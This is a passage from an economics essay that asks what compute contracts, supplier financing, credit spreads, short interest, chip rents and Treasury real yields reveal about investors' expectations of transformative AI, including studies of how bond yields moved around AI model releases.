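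In a December 2025 interview, Dario Amodei said that Anthropic has to order capacity years before it knows what revenue the capacity will bring, and that it plans around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile of its forecasts. If so, its contracts understate the demand it expects. But Anthropic signed most of them after the interview and may have become less cautious.

OpenAI looks more like the buyer in the 5% case. It expects to spend $278bn more than it takes in between 2026 and 2030, so it can pay its suppliers only if investors and lenders keep providing money. Still, a default would hurt OpenAI far more than a penalty would, because it trains its models in the data centres it would stop paying for.

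### When the seller funds the buyer

Supplier financing includes the shares that chip and cloud companies bought in OpenAI and Anthropic, but a seller can also lend money to a customer or guarantee the customer's debts. Car makers routinely lend to car buyers, but the practice has a bad history in technology booms. The telecom equipment maker Lucent agreed to lend up to $2bn to the wireless company Winstar, which bought Lucent's equipment and went bankrupt in 2001.

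An order is normally evidence that a buyer, or a lender with no stake in the sale, was willing to risk money on it. Supplier financing shifts some of that risk to the seller. In the example above, if the seller covers $8bn of the buyer's $10bn loss, the buyer expects to profit from signing at any probability above 2/202, or about 1%.

In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy 6 gigawatts of AMD's chips. In return, AMD gave it warrants, giving it the right to buy up to 160m new AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, at one cent each. OpenAI earns the shares in stages as it installs chips and as AMD's share price passes a series of targets, the last of them $600. At that price the shares would be worth $96bn, enough to pay for a large part of the order.

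AMD's shares rose 24% on the day of the announcement, adding about $63bn to the company's value, although the first chips were not due for another year. AMD had been struggling to win large customers from Nvidia, so it had reason to offer a discount to attract a famous buyer. The deal is therefore evidence about competition between chip makers as well as demand for AI.

In Ohio, Nvidia is supporting a data-centre campus that the developer SB Energy will build and OpenAI will rent for 20 years. OpenAI can take up to about 8 gigawatts, with the first 0.8 gigawatts expected by 2028, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026). *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI* (Dina, 2026) describes the terms of Nvidia's support. If OpenAI defaults, SB Energy must first look for another tenant at the same rent, and then for a buyer. Nvidia covers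 only the remaining shortfall, up to $105bn, and OpenAI has agreed to repay whatever Nvidia pays. In return, Nvidia becomes the only chip supplier for the first half of the site.

Press reports in July had put Nvidia's exposure at $250bn and described a guarantee of OpenAI's rent. Nvidia ended up promising $105bn, less than half of that, secured on buildings that another tenant could use. That fits a chip maker that is confident about demand for data centres but less sure about OpenAI. The $105bn is a ceiling, and the guarantee takes effect only as SB Energy completes each phase, according to 界面's *英伟达披露最高1180亿美元担保敞口，其中1050亿美元涉及OpenAI数据中心项目* (2026).

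Broadcom plays a similar role for Anthropic. A company set up to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic has about $35bn of debt, and Cape Fear Advisors found that Broadcom had guaranteed $29bn of it. Oracle's funding for the OpenAI contract includes financing from its own vendors. A single payment from an AI user can therefore support financial commitments at several levels, as capacity swaps did in the fibre boom.

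AI users have promised very little of their spending in advance. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, and most can leave with little or no notice, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. In June, Anthropic's customers had committed to about $10.8bn of future purchases, 4% of the minimum that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft.

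### What lenders' terms reveal

Debt now finances much data-centre construction. Companies had issued about $466bn of AI-related bonds in 2026 by October, compared with $101bn in all of 2025, according to *Financial Times* figures cited by Landoni and Wang. Lenders who doubt a project can't short the data centre, but they can charge more interest or lend less.

In *Belief Disagreements and Collateral Constraints* (2013), the economist Alp Simsek models optimists who borrow from more pessimistic lenders to buy an asset, which is the lenders' only security. Simsek found that lenders restrain some kinds of optimism far more than others. Suppose a data centre will be worth $150m, $100m or $50m, and lenders consider these outcomes equally likely, so they value it at $100m. Two optimists each value it at $108.3m, for different reasons.

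| Who | Chance of $50m | Chance of $100m | Chance of $150m | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenders | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | $100m |
| Ann, who thinks failure is unlikely | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 | $108.3m |
| Ben, who thinks great success is likely | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 | $108.3m |

Ann and Ben each want to borrow against the data centre and promise to repay $100m. Lenders expect to receive the full $100m two times in three and a building worth $50m otherwise, so they will lend the average, $83.3m. Ben agrees with them about the risk of failure, so Ben considers the loan fair and will pay up to $108.3m for the data centre. Ann thinks failure is less likely and expects to repay $91.7m on average, which makes the loan $8.3m too expensive in Ann's view. This cancels out all of Ann's optimism, so Ann will pay no more than $100m with this loan. Ann could take a safe loan of $50m instead, but would then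 need $58.3m of savings to pay $108.3m. Ben needs only $25m of savings to pay the same price with the larger loan.

So lenders restrain people who underestimate the chance of failure, but hardly affect people who overestimate the chance of a spectacular success. A lender gets back the same sum whether AI becomes a useful office tool or transforms the economy. Cheap loans to AI companies show that lenders consider a collapse unlikely, but not whether they expect transformative AI. Borrowers who do expect it can still bid up the price of chips and land.

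Investors can bet on whether lenders will be repaid by using credit default swaps, which insure against a borrower's default. The buyer pays a yearly premium and receives compensation if the borrower fails to pay. Pessimists don't have to borrow anything and can lose only the premiums, so this market is much more open to them than most markets for borrowing shares. Oracle became the favourite target, and the yearly cost of insuring its debt for five years rose from roughly 0.4% of the insured amount in the summer of 2025 to about 1.5% that December.

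The premium gives a rough probability of default. If creditors would recover 40% of their money and lose 60%, a premium of 1.5% implies a yearly chance of default of 1.5/60, or 2.5%. Over five years, the chance is about 12%. The true figure is probably lower, because sellers of the insurance charge extra for taking on risk and because some buyers were banks protecting loans they had already made to Oracle's data centres. The same calculation works with bond spreads, the extra interest a company pays compared with the government.

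Guarantees make these signals harder to interpret. A lender to SB Energy or to the owner of Anthropic's chips relies partly on Nvidia or Broadcom for repayment, so a low interest rate may reflect trust in the chip maker rather than in demand for the data centre. Landoni and Wang report that buyers wanted more default protection in 2026. They also cite a warning from the credit-rating agency S&P Global that some technology companies may have more AI-related debt than their published figures show.

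### Betting against the companies that hold the contracts

CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips, is the clearest example of a listed company whose value depends on compute contracts. Committed contracts, typically take-or-pay (the customer pays even if it doesn't use the computing power), brought in 96% of its revenue in 2024. Investors were wary when it listed in March 2025. CoreWeave had planned to sell 49m shares at $47 to $55 but sold 37.5m at $40, and Nvidia, its main supplier, ordered about a sixth of the shares sold. Only about 8% of the company's shares were available to trade after the listing.

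By 20 June CoreWeave's shares had reached $187. They were scarce, and the fees to borrow them were in double digits. In mid-August the company reported a larger loss than analysts expected, and two days later its lock-up ended. The shares fell by about a third that week, to around $100. The two events came too close together to separate their effects, but the pattern matches that of the 1999 internet listings.

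Even a very high borrowing fee mattered less than timing. With a fee of 50% a year, someone who shorted CoreWeave at the June peak would have gained 47% from the fall by mid-August and paid about 8% of the share's value in fees. Someone who shorted at $100 in late May would have been down 87% within a month and, after fees, would have made nothing by mid-August.

Tunguz (2026), in *The AI Skepticism Map*, measured how heavily investors were betting against different kinds of AI company in mid-2026.

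| Type of company | Median proportion of shares sold short |
|---|---|
| AI cloud companies such as CoreWeave | 16.8% |
| Developer tools and infrastructure software | 9.5% |
| Business software and AI applications | 8.9% |
| Nvidia | 1.2% |
| Largest cloud companies | 1.1% |

The proportion of AI cloud companies' shares sold short had grown by 60% in a year. A year earlier, the software company C3.ai had been the most heavily shorted of 61 AI stocks, at 24.4% (Scheid and Sabater, 2025, *AI stock boom starts to stumble as investors increase bets against sector*). By mid-2026, C3.ai had reached 32.2% and the voice-AI company SoundHound 36.3%.

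Doubters have therefore mostly bet against the companies that borrowed heavily to fulfil compute contracts, and much less against the chip makers and tech giants that would suffer if demand for AI itself disappeared. Nvidia is cheap to short, so its low short interest means that, on balance, few investors wanted to. Some short sales are hedges rather than bets against a company. Many AI cloud companies have sold bonds that convert into shares, and buyers of those bonds often short the shares to protect themselves if the price falls.

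Tunguz names Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose fund also bought Anthropic shares, among those betting heavily against AI stocks. An investor who expects powerful AI soon can evidently still short an AI company if they think someone else will earn the profits.

Michael Burry, who became famous for betting against American mortgages before 2008, bought puts on Nvidia and the data-analysis company Palantir in 2025. Newspapers put the Palantir bet at $912m, the value of the 5m shares the puts covered. Burry said the puts cost $9.2m, or $1.84 a share, and gave him the right to sell at $50 until 2027. Palantir was trading at around $200, so the puts would be worth exercising only if the price fell by about three-quarters in little more than a year. The options let Burry take a large position without risking a margin call, but the price had to fall before they expired. By the time the positions became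 public, Burry was closing his fund to outside investors, having written that its "estimation of value" was "not in sync with the markets".

Experienced short sellers agree that the hard part is timing a fall. In The Economist's *AI bubble fears in focus*, Andrew Left expects to miss the first 15% to 20% of any decline. Jim Chanos recalls that telecom companies' sales and orders kept rising for several quarters after share prices turned in March 2000. If that happens again, compute contracts will look healthiest just after investors have lost confidence in them. Fewer specialists are left to push prices down, since Chanos's firm closed to outside clients in 2023 after they withdrew money, a common limit to arbitrage, and Left was facing fraud charges from an American investigation into short sellers.

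Listed shares react quickly to doubts about a contract's buyer. On 8 October 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was approaching $50bn, when investors had been assuming about $70bn. CoreWeave fell 8% that day, Oracle 6% and Nvidia 3%, according to a comparison of AI contracts by Cape Fear Advisors. Much of the gap arose because Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners in its revenue and OpenAI does not. Oracle's shares had risen 36% in one day in September 2025, when its backlog of contracts jumped, but lost the whole gain by mid-November.

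Investors can also refuse to buy. SB Energy, the developer of the Ohio campus, reported a contract backlog of $439bn, more than 2,000 times its 2025 revenue of $213.5m, but expected to collect only about $1bn of it within two years. It postponed its listing in September because investors would not pay the $50bn valuation it wanted, despite the backlog.

### The price of renting a chip

Rental prices measure current demand for computing power more directly than contracts do. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that a one-year rental of an H100, a chip Nvidia began selling in 2022, cost about $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026. The high prices Anthropic paid for short-notice computing in the third quarter suggest supply was still tight.

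This counts against one of Burry's main arguments, that cloud companies overstate their profits by spreading the cost of chips over five or six years when the chips become obsolete in two or three. A company that spends $60bn on chips records a cost of $10bn a year over six years, but $20bn a year over three. If chips lost their value that fast, the H100 should have been nearly worthless by 2026, yet customers were paying more for it than they had six months earlier. However, a general shortage can hold up the price of old chips until enough new ones arrive.

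A few firms have begun to offer swaps and futures that pay out according to an index of chip rents. A pessimist can sell these contracts as easily as an optimist can buy them, so a deep market in contracts for 2030 would be a good check on the companies' promises. So far the market is tiny and its contracts are short-term. Its prices would also need careful interpretation, because the rent of any given chip falls as better chips replace it, even while total demand is growing.

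### What the spending implies about demand

The best evidence comes from buyers that pay out of their own profits and can't cancel. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft expected in July 2026 to invest $720bn to $745bn that year, about 78% more than in 2025. Not all of this is for AI, and some of it may be meant to protect existing business. Suppose that $100bn of capacity would bring in $300bn if demand arrived, and that a company without it would also lose $300bn of existing business. Building then makes sense if the probability of that demand is above 17%, compared with 33% if no existing business were at risk. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in 2025 that wasting a couple of hundred billion dollars would be unfortunate but that the risk of building too little was greater.

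Landoni and Wang work out how much annual revenue one year of such spending would need to bring in. They get about $261bn using an estimate from Boston Consulting Group, and about $879bn using harsher assumptions by the investor Harris Kupperman. OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of roughly $130bn in the autumn. OpenAI expects revenue of $350bn in 2030, which means growth of 77% a year. If both companies grew that fast, their combined revenue would reach $261bn in a little over a year and $879bn in just over three. Further investment in 2027 and 2028 would raise the revenue needed, but other companies' AI revenue would count towards it.

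Anthropic's payment schedule gives a similar horizon. It expects to incur $451.6bn of its $900.9bn of commitments before the end of 2030. These costs average about $117bn a year after the first 12 months. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent 58 cents on computing and infrastructure for each dollar of revenue. At the same ratio, $117bn would correspond to revenue of about $200bn a year, two and a half times the level of October 2026. The commitments are a bet on fast growth, but a company could reach that revenue by selling better versions of what it sells now.

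The remaining $449bn is spread over 2031 to 2045, or about $30bn a year. Anthropic almost certainly doesn't expect to need less computing power then. Companies rarely order chips that nobody has designed yet, so they order only a few years ahead, whatever they believe about the 2030s. A laboratory that expects transformative AI in 2032 and one that expects it in 2045 could sign the same contracts for 2028.

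The leases that reach into the 2040s are mostly for buildings and electricity. TeraWulf, a data-centre company, has leased Anthropic about 400 megawatts in Kentucky for 20 years, and OpenAI's Ohio lease is also for 20 years. The buildings' owners are betting that someone will want a powered building in 2045, even if that tenant runs ordinary software instead of AI.

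## Government bond yields, a market open to both sides

Nobody can short a compute contract, and holders of most Anthropic shares still cannot sell them. US government bonds (Treasuries) have neither restriction. Investors hold about $32tn of them and can short them cheaply, whether directly, with futures contracts, or through funds that short them. Treasury prices should therefore not have the upward bias that private rounds and new listings have because pessimists cannot trade.

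Treasury yields also depend on expectations about AI, though not on which company wins. A bond's yield is the yearly return to someone who buys it now and holds it until the government repays. When people want to lend less, bond prices fall and yields rise. People who expect to be much richer or to die soon have little reason to lend, so yields should rise if investors expect transformative AI soon.

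The most useful yields here are on Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS), whose payments rise with consumer prices. A TIPS yield of 3% is a return of 3% a year above inflation, which economists call a real interest rate.

### Why expected growth raises interest rates

Suppose that a person will spend *c*₀ this year and *c*₁ next year. Economists usually assume that an extra dollar matters less to people who already spend a lot. Under the common assumption of log utility, an extra dollar is worth 1/*c* to someone who spends *c*. Lending a dollar therefore costs 1/*c*₀ now. It brings back *e*^*r* dollars next year, each worth 1/*c*₁, and the lender marks the total down by *e*^−*ρ* out of impatience. The person has no reason to lend more or less when the two sides are equal:

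1/*c*₀ = *e*^−*ρ* × *e*^*r* × 1/*c*₁

This rearranges to *r* = *ρ* + *g*, where *g* is the growth rate of spending. With impatience of 1% and growth of 2%, the real interest rate is 3%. The general version, the Ramsey rule, is *r* = *ρ* + *σg*, where *σ* measures how much people dislike uneven spending over time. Log utility sets *σ* to 1.

When growth is uncertain, the lender averages over the possibilities:

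*e*^−*r* = *e*^−*ρ* × average of *e*^−*g*

Suppose there is a 20% chance that transformative AI makes spending grow by 30% next year (in logs, or 35% in ordinary terms) and an 80% chance of the usual 2%. The average of e^(−growth) is 0.8 × 0.980 + 0.2 × 0.741 = 0.932, and the interest rate comes to about 8%. Putting the average growth rate of 7.6% into the Ramsey rule would give 8.6%, which is too high because lenders care more about the outcome in which they stay relatively poor.

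If a 20% chance of extinction replaces the boom, the second term disappears because repayment is worth nothing to a dead lender. The average drops to 0.784, and the interest rate rises to about 25%.

Over 30 years the two cases look much more alike. If transformative AI arrived in ten years and spending then grew by 30% a year for 20 years, people would end up about 400 times richer than when it arrived. A dollar repaid then would mean almost nothing to them, so the prospect of enormous wealth would deter someone from holding a 30-year bond nearly as much as the prospect of extinction. If *p* is the chance that either happens well before repayment, the yearly yield has to rise by about −ln(1 − *p*)/30.

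| Chance of transformative AI or extinction well before repayment | Rise in the 30-year real yield |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 points |
| 20% | 0.7 points |
| 50% | 2.3 points |
| 90% | 7.7 points |

### The argument from low interest rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, who had dismissed share prices as a guide to AI timelines, based their January 2023 argument on this link. They used AI researcher Ajeya Cotra's forecast, which implied a 45% chance of transformative AI by 2043. They assumed that such AI would have a 15% chance of being unaligned and killing everyone, and that otherwise the economy would grow by 30% a year. Their model then gives a 30-year real interest rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.8% if transformative AI is impossible. A 50% chance of transformative AI within ten years would add 6.5 percentage points, and a 50% chance within five years would add 13.

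At the end of 2022 the actual 30-year rate was 1.6%. Britain had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond in autumn 2021 at a yield of −2.4%, so the buyers had accepted a guaranteed loss after inflation. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for the next 30 to 50 years or investors were badly wrong. They leaned towards the first, because traders could make a fortune from an error that large. Treasuries in private hands were worth about $17tn, and their prices would fall by about 4% for each percentage point rise in yields. A rise of three points would cost holders about $2tn, and short sellers could gain some of that.

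The bond argument, unlike one based on share prices, applies whether AI turns out well or catastrophically. In the model, raising the chance that the AI is unaligned from 0% to 100% raises the 30-year rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%. An observer can therefore ask when investors expect transformative AI without first working out whether they expect it to go well.

There is decent evidence linking real interest rates to expected growth, but only thin evidence linking them to the risk of extinction. In data from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher inflation-linked yields came before faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. But interest rates and growth both drifted down over the same decades, so many of the data points are effectively one observation. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, added inflation forecasts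 for 89 countries and found the same relationship. They also found that real rates responded to bursts of valuable patents, which raise expected growth for reasons that have little to do with interest rates.

The evidence on extinction risk comes from individuals who learned they would live longer or shorter lives. When a new AIDS treatment reached parts of Malawi and people there expected to live longer, they saved more and spent more on schooling. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These cases suggest that people who expect to die sooner invest less, but nobody has measured how a whole bond market responds to extinction risk.

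### Real yields in December 2026

Real yields have risen a long way since Chow and colleagues wrote. On 3 December 2026 the 30-year TIPS yielded 3.31% and the 10-year TIPS 2.93%, according to Yicai's *美债价格在非农前夜冲高回落* (2026). In August the Treasury had auctioned 30-year TIPS at 2.973%, already the highest auction yield since October 2001 (TipsWatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026)).

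The table applies the rule for 30-year yields to several starting points. The last column assumes that AI caused the whole change since each starting date, and that investors had previously given transformative AI no chance. The 2021 and 2025 yields come from Multpl's *30 Year Real Interest Rate*, and the peak comes from Advisor Perspectives' *3% Real TIPS Yields* (2026).

| Starting point | 30-year real yield then | Change to 3 December 2026 | Implied chance of transformative AI well before 2056 |
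|---|---|---|---|
| Peak, 1998 to 2001 | 4.40% | −1.1 points | none |
| November 2021 (lowest) | −0.44% | +3.8 points | 68% |
| End of 2022 | 1.6% | +1.7 points | 40% |
| 15 December 2025 | 2.61% | +0.7 points | 19% |

The answer depends almost entirely on the starting point, because many things besides AI move real yields. At times around 2000, investors demanded real yields of at least 4%, though hardly any of them were thinking about transformative AI.

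Analysts disagree about what drove yields up in 2026. Inflation expectations seem to explain little of the rise. The ordinary 30-year yield rose from about 4.8% at the end of 2025 to 5.42%, slightly less than the real yield did, so investors were not asking for more compensation for long-run inflation. The main candidate explanations are government deficits, borrowing by AI companies and hopes of faster growth. *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (The News International, 2026) reports that strategists at the Dutch bank ING attribute about a fifth of the recent rise in long yields to AI, mostly through growth expectations rather than companies' borrowing. If a fifth of the past year's 0.7-point rise came from that source, the implied chance of transformative AI in the last row would fall from 19% to about 4%. Jacob Manoukian of JPMorgan Private Bank likewise suggested in August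 that long yields might reflect an expected productivity boom (Yasmin, 2026, *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise*).

The economist Robin Brooks attributes high long-term yields to the government deficit. In *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?*, Brooks (2026) finds that corporate borrowing was far below its level in the internet boom, while government borrowing was unusually large. In *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, Brooks (2026) finds that long yields hardly moved when AI shares fell sharply in early November over fears of tighter rules on data centres. Yields should have dropped if data-centre spending had been holding them up.

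One such week cannot settle the matter. In October, during an earlier AI scare, the 10-year yield fell 0.09 percentage points in a day to 5.10%, despite two worse-than-expected inflation reports (Yardeni, *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*, 2026). On 23 November, the day of Nvidia's rebound, the 30-year yield fell by only 0.006 percentage points (Dow Jones, *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%*, 2026).

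### What yields did when AI models came out

Comparing yields just before and after news about AI removes much of the influence of deficits and inflation, which change little in a few weeks. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) makes this comparison for major model releases. Its July 2026 version covers 30 release dates at Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025.

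Treasury yields fell around the model releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for at least six weeks. TIPS yields fell too, so lower expected inflation does not explain the whole drop. The decline usually began 10 to 15 trading days before the release. Andrews and Farboodi think this may reflect leaks, since outside testers often get models early.

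Thirty events is a small sample, and yields move for many reasons, so the researchers used tests designed for small samples. In one, they picked 30 fake release dates at random, matching the real number in each year, and measured the change in yields around those dates. They repeated this 5,000 times and counted how often chance alone produced a change as large as the real one. This test assumes that the labs' release dates are effectively random within a year. Another test avoids that assumption by keeping the real release dates and sliding the whole series of yields backwards or forwards by up to 199 trading days, so that the releases line up with the wrong yields.

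They also separated good news from bad using Metaculus, a forecasting website where volunteers predict when a general AI system will meet a fixed list of criteria. The median forecast date moved earlier around 17 of the releases and later around the other 13. The table gives the *p*-values, which are the probabilities that chance would produce a change this large, corrected for testing many bonds at once.

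| Releases | Random dates, 15 days either side | Random dates, 30 days either side | Shifted yields, 15 days either side | Shifted yields, 30 days either side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 that brought forecasts closer | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 that pushed forecasts back | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Yields fell mainly around releases that made forecasters expect AI sooner. A separate test compared the releases' ranking by how far the forecast moved with their ranking by how far yields moved. For 10-year TIPS, the correlation was 0.61 over the 15 days either side of a release. Over 30 days it was much weaker and could easily be due to chance.

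Yields still fell around the good-news releases when Andrews and Farboodi dropped any one, two or three dates, although some combinations made the fall statistically insignificant. The result also held when they allowed for other economic news, and when they drew the fake dates only from the dates of Federal Reserve meetings, inflation reports or technology conferences, in case the labs had timed their releases around such events.

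Still, neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia's shares moved unusually around the releases. It would be strange for a new model to change investors' view of the whole economy's future without moving the share price of the main AI chip maker, unless higher expected profits happened to cancel out some opposite effect. Yields also fell on good news but did not rise on bad news, which is odd. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the bad news wasn't really bad. On a different Metaculus question, about whether human-level AI will exist before 2040, the probability rose on average even around the 13 disappointing releases, by 0.5 points compared with 1.3 points for the others. But that probability has stayed above 95% since autumn 2023, so the evidence for this explanation comes from a handful of early releases.

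### What a fall in yields could mean

Under the Ramsey rule, good news about AI should raise yields, so a fall in yields means lower expected growth or a lower chance of an extreme outcome. Andrews and Farboodi interpreted the data that way in the first version of their paper, which covered releases in 2023 and 2024. The Marginal Revolution blog post *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) discusses that version and concludes that markets do not.

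The July 2026 version is more cautious. With *σ* set to 2, the average release would have lowered either expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 percentage points. Over 30 releases, the growth effect would add up to about 1.5 points, most of the economy's ordinary growth rate. It is hard to believe that three years of rapid AI progress persuaded investors to expect near-stagnation. Extreme outcomes can't be the whole explanation either. Ordinary Treasuries and TIPS that mature on the same day would be equally worthless after an extinction, so a change in that risk should not affect the ratio of their prices, but the ratio moved. Andrews and Farboodi now conclude only that investors take transformative AI seriously, since something about the releases moved a market with no direct connection to AI.

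Several economists think yields can fall because investors expect *more* growth. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (Hanno Lustig, with Kung and Paron, April 2026) bases this argument on the government's budget. When the economy grows faster, tax revenue rises quickly because people move into higher tax brackets, but spending on pensions and health care barely changes. Extra productivity growth of 0.1 points a year would make the government's debt worth about $1.3tn more and, if investors fully allowed for it, would lower yields by about 0.7 points. The first version's 17 releases had lowered the 10-year yield by an average of 0.09 points over 15 days. In this account, that would mean expected growth rose by about 0.013 points per release.

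The same movement in yields therefore implies a sizeable cut in growth under one theory and a small rise under the other. The budget theory has its own weaknesses. It fails if Congress hands the extra revenue back in tax cuts, as it did in 2001 and 2003. If lenders had come to see the government as safer, the cost of insuring its debt against default should also have dropped, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern in that cost.

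The economist Caleb Maresca offers a different reason in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In his model, AI makes shareholders much richer while automating other people's jobs. Those other people hold the safe bonds, and because they expect to be poorer, they save more and accept a lower yield. The safe interest rate falls to nearly zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11%, and the extra return that investors demand on shares grows from 6% to over 20%. Ricardo Caballero reaches a similar result by assuming that AI enriches people who already save most of their income.

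Nicholas Decker, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), questions whether an extra dollar would matter less to people made richer by AI. If AI leads to wonderful new products, a dollar in 2040 might buy more happiness than a dollar today, which would give people a reason to save more. A commenter on the essay *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates* accepts that this weakens the argument from low rates, but still expects most investors who foresee a boom to think an extra dollar will matter less to them once they are richer.

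Daniel Björkegren (2026) found evidence that may help to choose between these theories. Andrews and Farboodi studied only closed models, which only the developer can run or modify. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren added open-weight models, which anyone can download, from developers such as Meta, Alibaba and Mistral, for a total of 47 releases. Fifteen days after a release, 30-year yields had fallen by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points if the model was closed and risen by 0.11 to 0.15 points if it was open. With both kinds together, the effect was about zero.

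The budget theory doesn't easily explain this, because open models should also raise growth and tax revenue. Unequal gains explain it better, since closed models may leave the profits with a few companies while open ones spread them more widely. Open models may also lead ordinary companies to borrow and invest. But the evidence is fragile, and in some tests the rise after open releases could have been chance. Björkegren also found no meaningful difference between releases that brought forecasts closer and those that pushed them back, and Andrews and Farboodi's July result depends on that distinction.

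### Whether a bet on transformative AI can pay

Critics of Chow and colleagues argue that the Treasury market is one-sided too. An investor who expects transformative AI can easily short long-term bonds but, like a buyer of AI shares, benefits only if the profit comes while money still matters. The trade is therefore a bet that other investors will come to agree in time. If believers avoid the trade for that reason, yields stay too low, much as AI share prices stay too high when doubters cannot short them.

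An investor shorts $100,000 of long-term TIPS whose price moves by about 20% for each point of change in yields. If yields rise three points, as they would have under Cotra's forecast, the position gains about $45,000 (less than $60,000 because each further rise moves the price a little less). The short seller pays the bond's 3.3% real yield but earns interest on the cash from the sale. With two-year TIPS at 2.8%, the difference costs roughly $500 a year, or $5,000 over ten years. The bet is worthwhile if the chance that yields rise within ten years is above 5/45, or about 11%. This calculation counts the $5,000 as a full loss even in a world where money no longer matters.

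Chow and colleagues reply that the objection requires both an extremely fast takeoff and markets that are very slow to notice it. The early weeks of Covid-19, which commenters on their post debated, are a partial guide. Some people in their circle were warning of a pandemic by late January 2020, and American shares began to crash on 20 February, about three weeks before the general public understood what was coming. Three weeks' warning of AI's arrival would give investors time to make a profit but little time to enjoy it.

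The main drawback is that yields also move for reasons unrelated to AI. Between 27 February and 5 October 2026 the ordinary 30-year yield rose by one percentage point, and over the next seven weeks it fell by more than a third of that amount. If yields fell by one point, the investor in the example would lose about $22,000 and might face a margin call. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has written about shorting 30-year government bonds, but few professionals can wait a decade to be proved right. One commenter with knowledge of the trading firm Jane Street wrote that nobody there makes bets on interest rates that last for years. Another doubted that traders had any probability of transformative AI in mind. If they didn't, the price cannot reflect one, but that comment dates from 2023, before most of the releases that moved yields.

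Chow and colleagues' second answer is that believers should borrow. Someone who thinks humanity has a 50% chance of extinction next year and can borrow $10 at no interest expects to repay only $5 on average. Borrowers get the money first, so they can still benefit if AI arrives suddenly. This answer is good for one person but weaker for the market, because most people can borrow large sums cheaply only against a house, and only as much as their income allows. If a million believers each borrowed an extra $200,000, the total would be $200bn, less than 1% of the Treasury market. Yields would hardly move until far more people, or people with far more money, changed their plans.

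The objection also assumes that money stops mattering once AI arrives, which may be wrong. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models a world in which AI takes over all human work, and each household receives a share of the AI labour in proportion to the capital it owns on that day. Wealth is then especially valuable just before AI arrives, so people save more to secure a larger share. Since everyone does the same, nobody ends up with a larger share, and they have all spent less than they wanted to.

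Extra saving doesn't lower interest rates here as it normally would, because only capital, not bonds, earns a claim on AI labour. Suppose $100 of capital earns $3 a year and also gives its owner a 2% yearly chance of getting AI labour worth $400. That chance is worth about $8 a year, so nobody would lend $100 for less than about $11 a year. With timelines based on Cotra's and Metaculus's forecasts, one-year rates in the model rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% when wealth doesn't affect who gets the AI labour.

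Maresca's two models predict either very high rates or rates near zero, depending mainly on whether the people who set bond yields expect to share in the gains from AI. On 3 December 2026, two-year TIPS yielded 2.81%. That yield is hard to reconcile with investors rushing to own capital before transformative AI arrives, but it gives little evidence about whether investors expect transformative AI that others will own.

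## Hype and prediction markets

Investors can use the bond market to bet against almost any growth forecast, but much of the enthusiasm about AI appears only in reports and press releases from consultants, journalists and founders, which sceptics cannot short. Prediction markets let sceptics bet, but often only small sums.

### The hype cycle

The research firm Gartner has published its hype cycle, a curve of expectations about new technologies, since the 1990s. Expectations climb to a "peak of inflated expectations" after a breakthrough. When early users report poor performance and low returns, expectations fall into a "trough of disillusionment". They recover as people learn what the technology is good for, and level off once it is in ordinary use. According to Gartner, the cycle often takes three to five years, though some technologies drop out along the way. *Understanding Gartner's Hype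 Cycles* (Linden and Fenn, 2003) offered the curve to companies as a guide to when to adopt a technology.

Gartner's analysts decide where each technology sits on the Hype Cycle curve. Expectations have no unit, so an outsider cannot check the position, and nobody can profit from showing that it is wrong.

The curve is also a poor description of what usually happens. The technology critic David Gerard traces the idea to a short magazine article by Howard Fosdick, who admitted he had no figures to support it. According to a summary on Spokes.wiki, *The Economist* looked for the pattern in 2024 and found that perhaps a fifth of technologies went from excitement through despondency to wide use. Six in ten of those that entered the trough never recovered. According to a summary in *Worth Reading* (2020), the investor Michael Mullany reviewed 20 years of Gartner's charts and found that many technologies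 died and that some major ones became mainstream without anyone noticing.

In 2025 Gartner placed generative AI, the kind that writes text and makes images, in the trough of disillusionment in its hype cycle. Between September 2025 and October 2026, Anthropic's annualised revenue grew about 16-fold. Many companies may well have been disappointed with their AI projects in 2025, but their disappointment was a poor predictor of what customers would spend a year later.

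### What a fashionable name is worth

Enthusiasm does raise share prices when a company associates itself with a fashion. Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau (2001), in *A Rose.com by Any Other Name*, studied companies that adopted internet-style names during the boom. Their shares gained about 74% more than expected over the ten days around the announcement. The gain was similar whether or not the company did much business on the internet.

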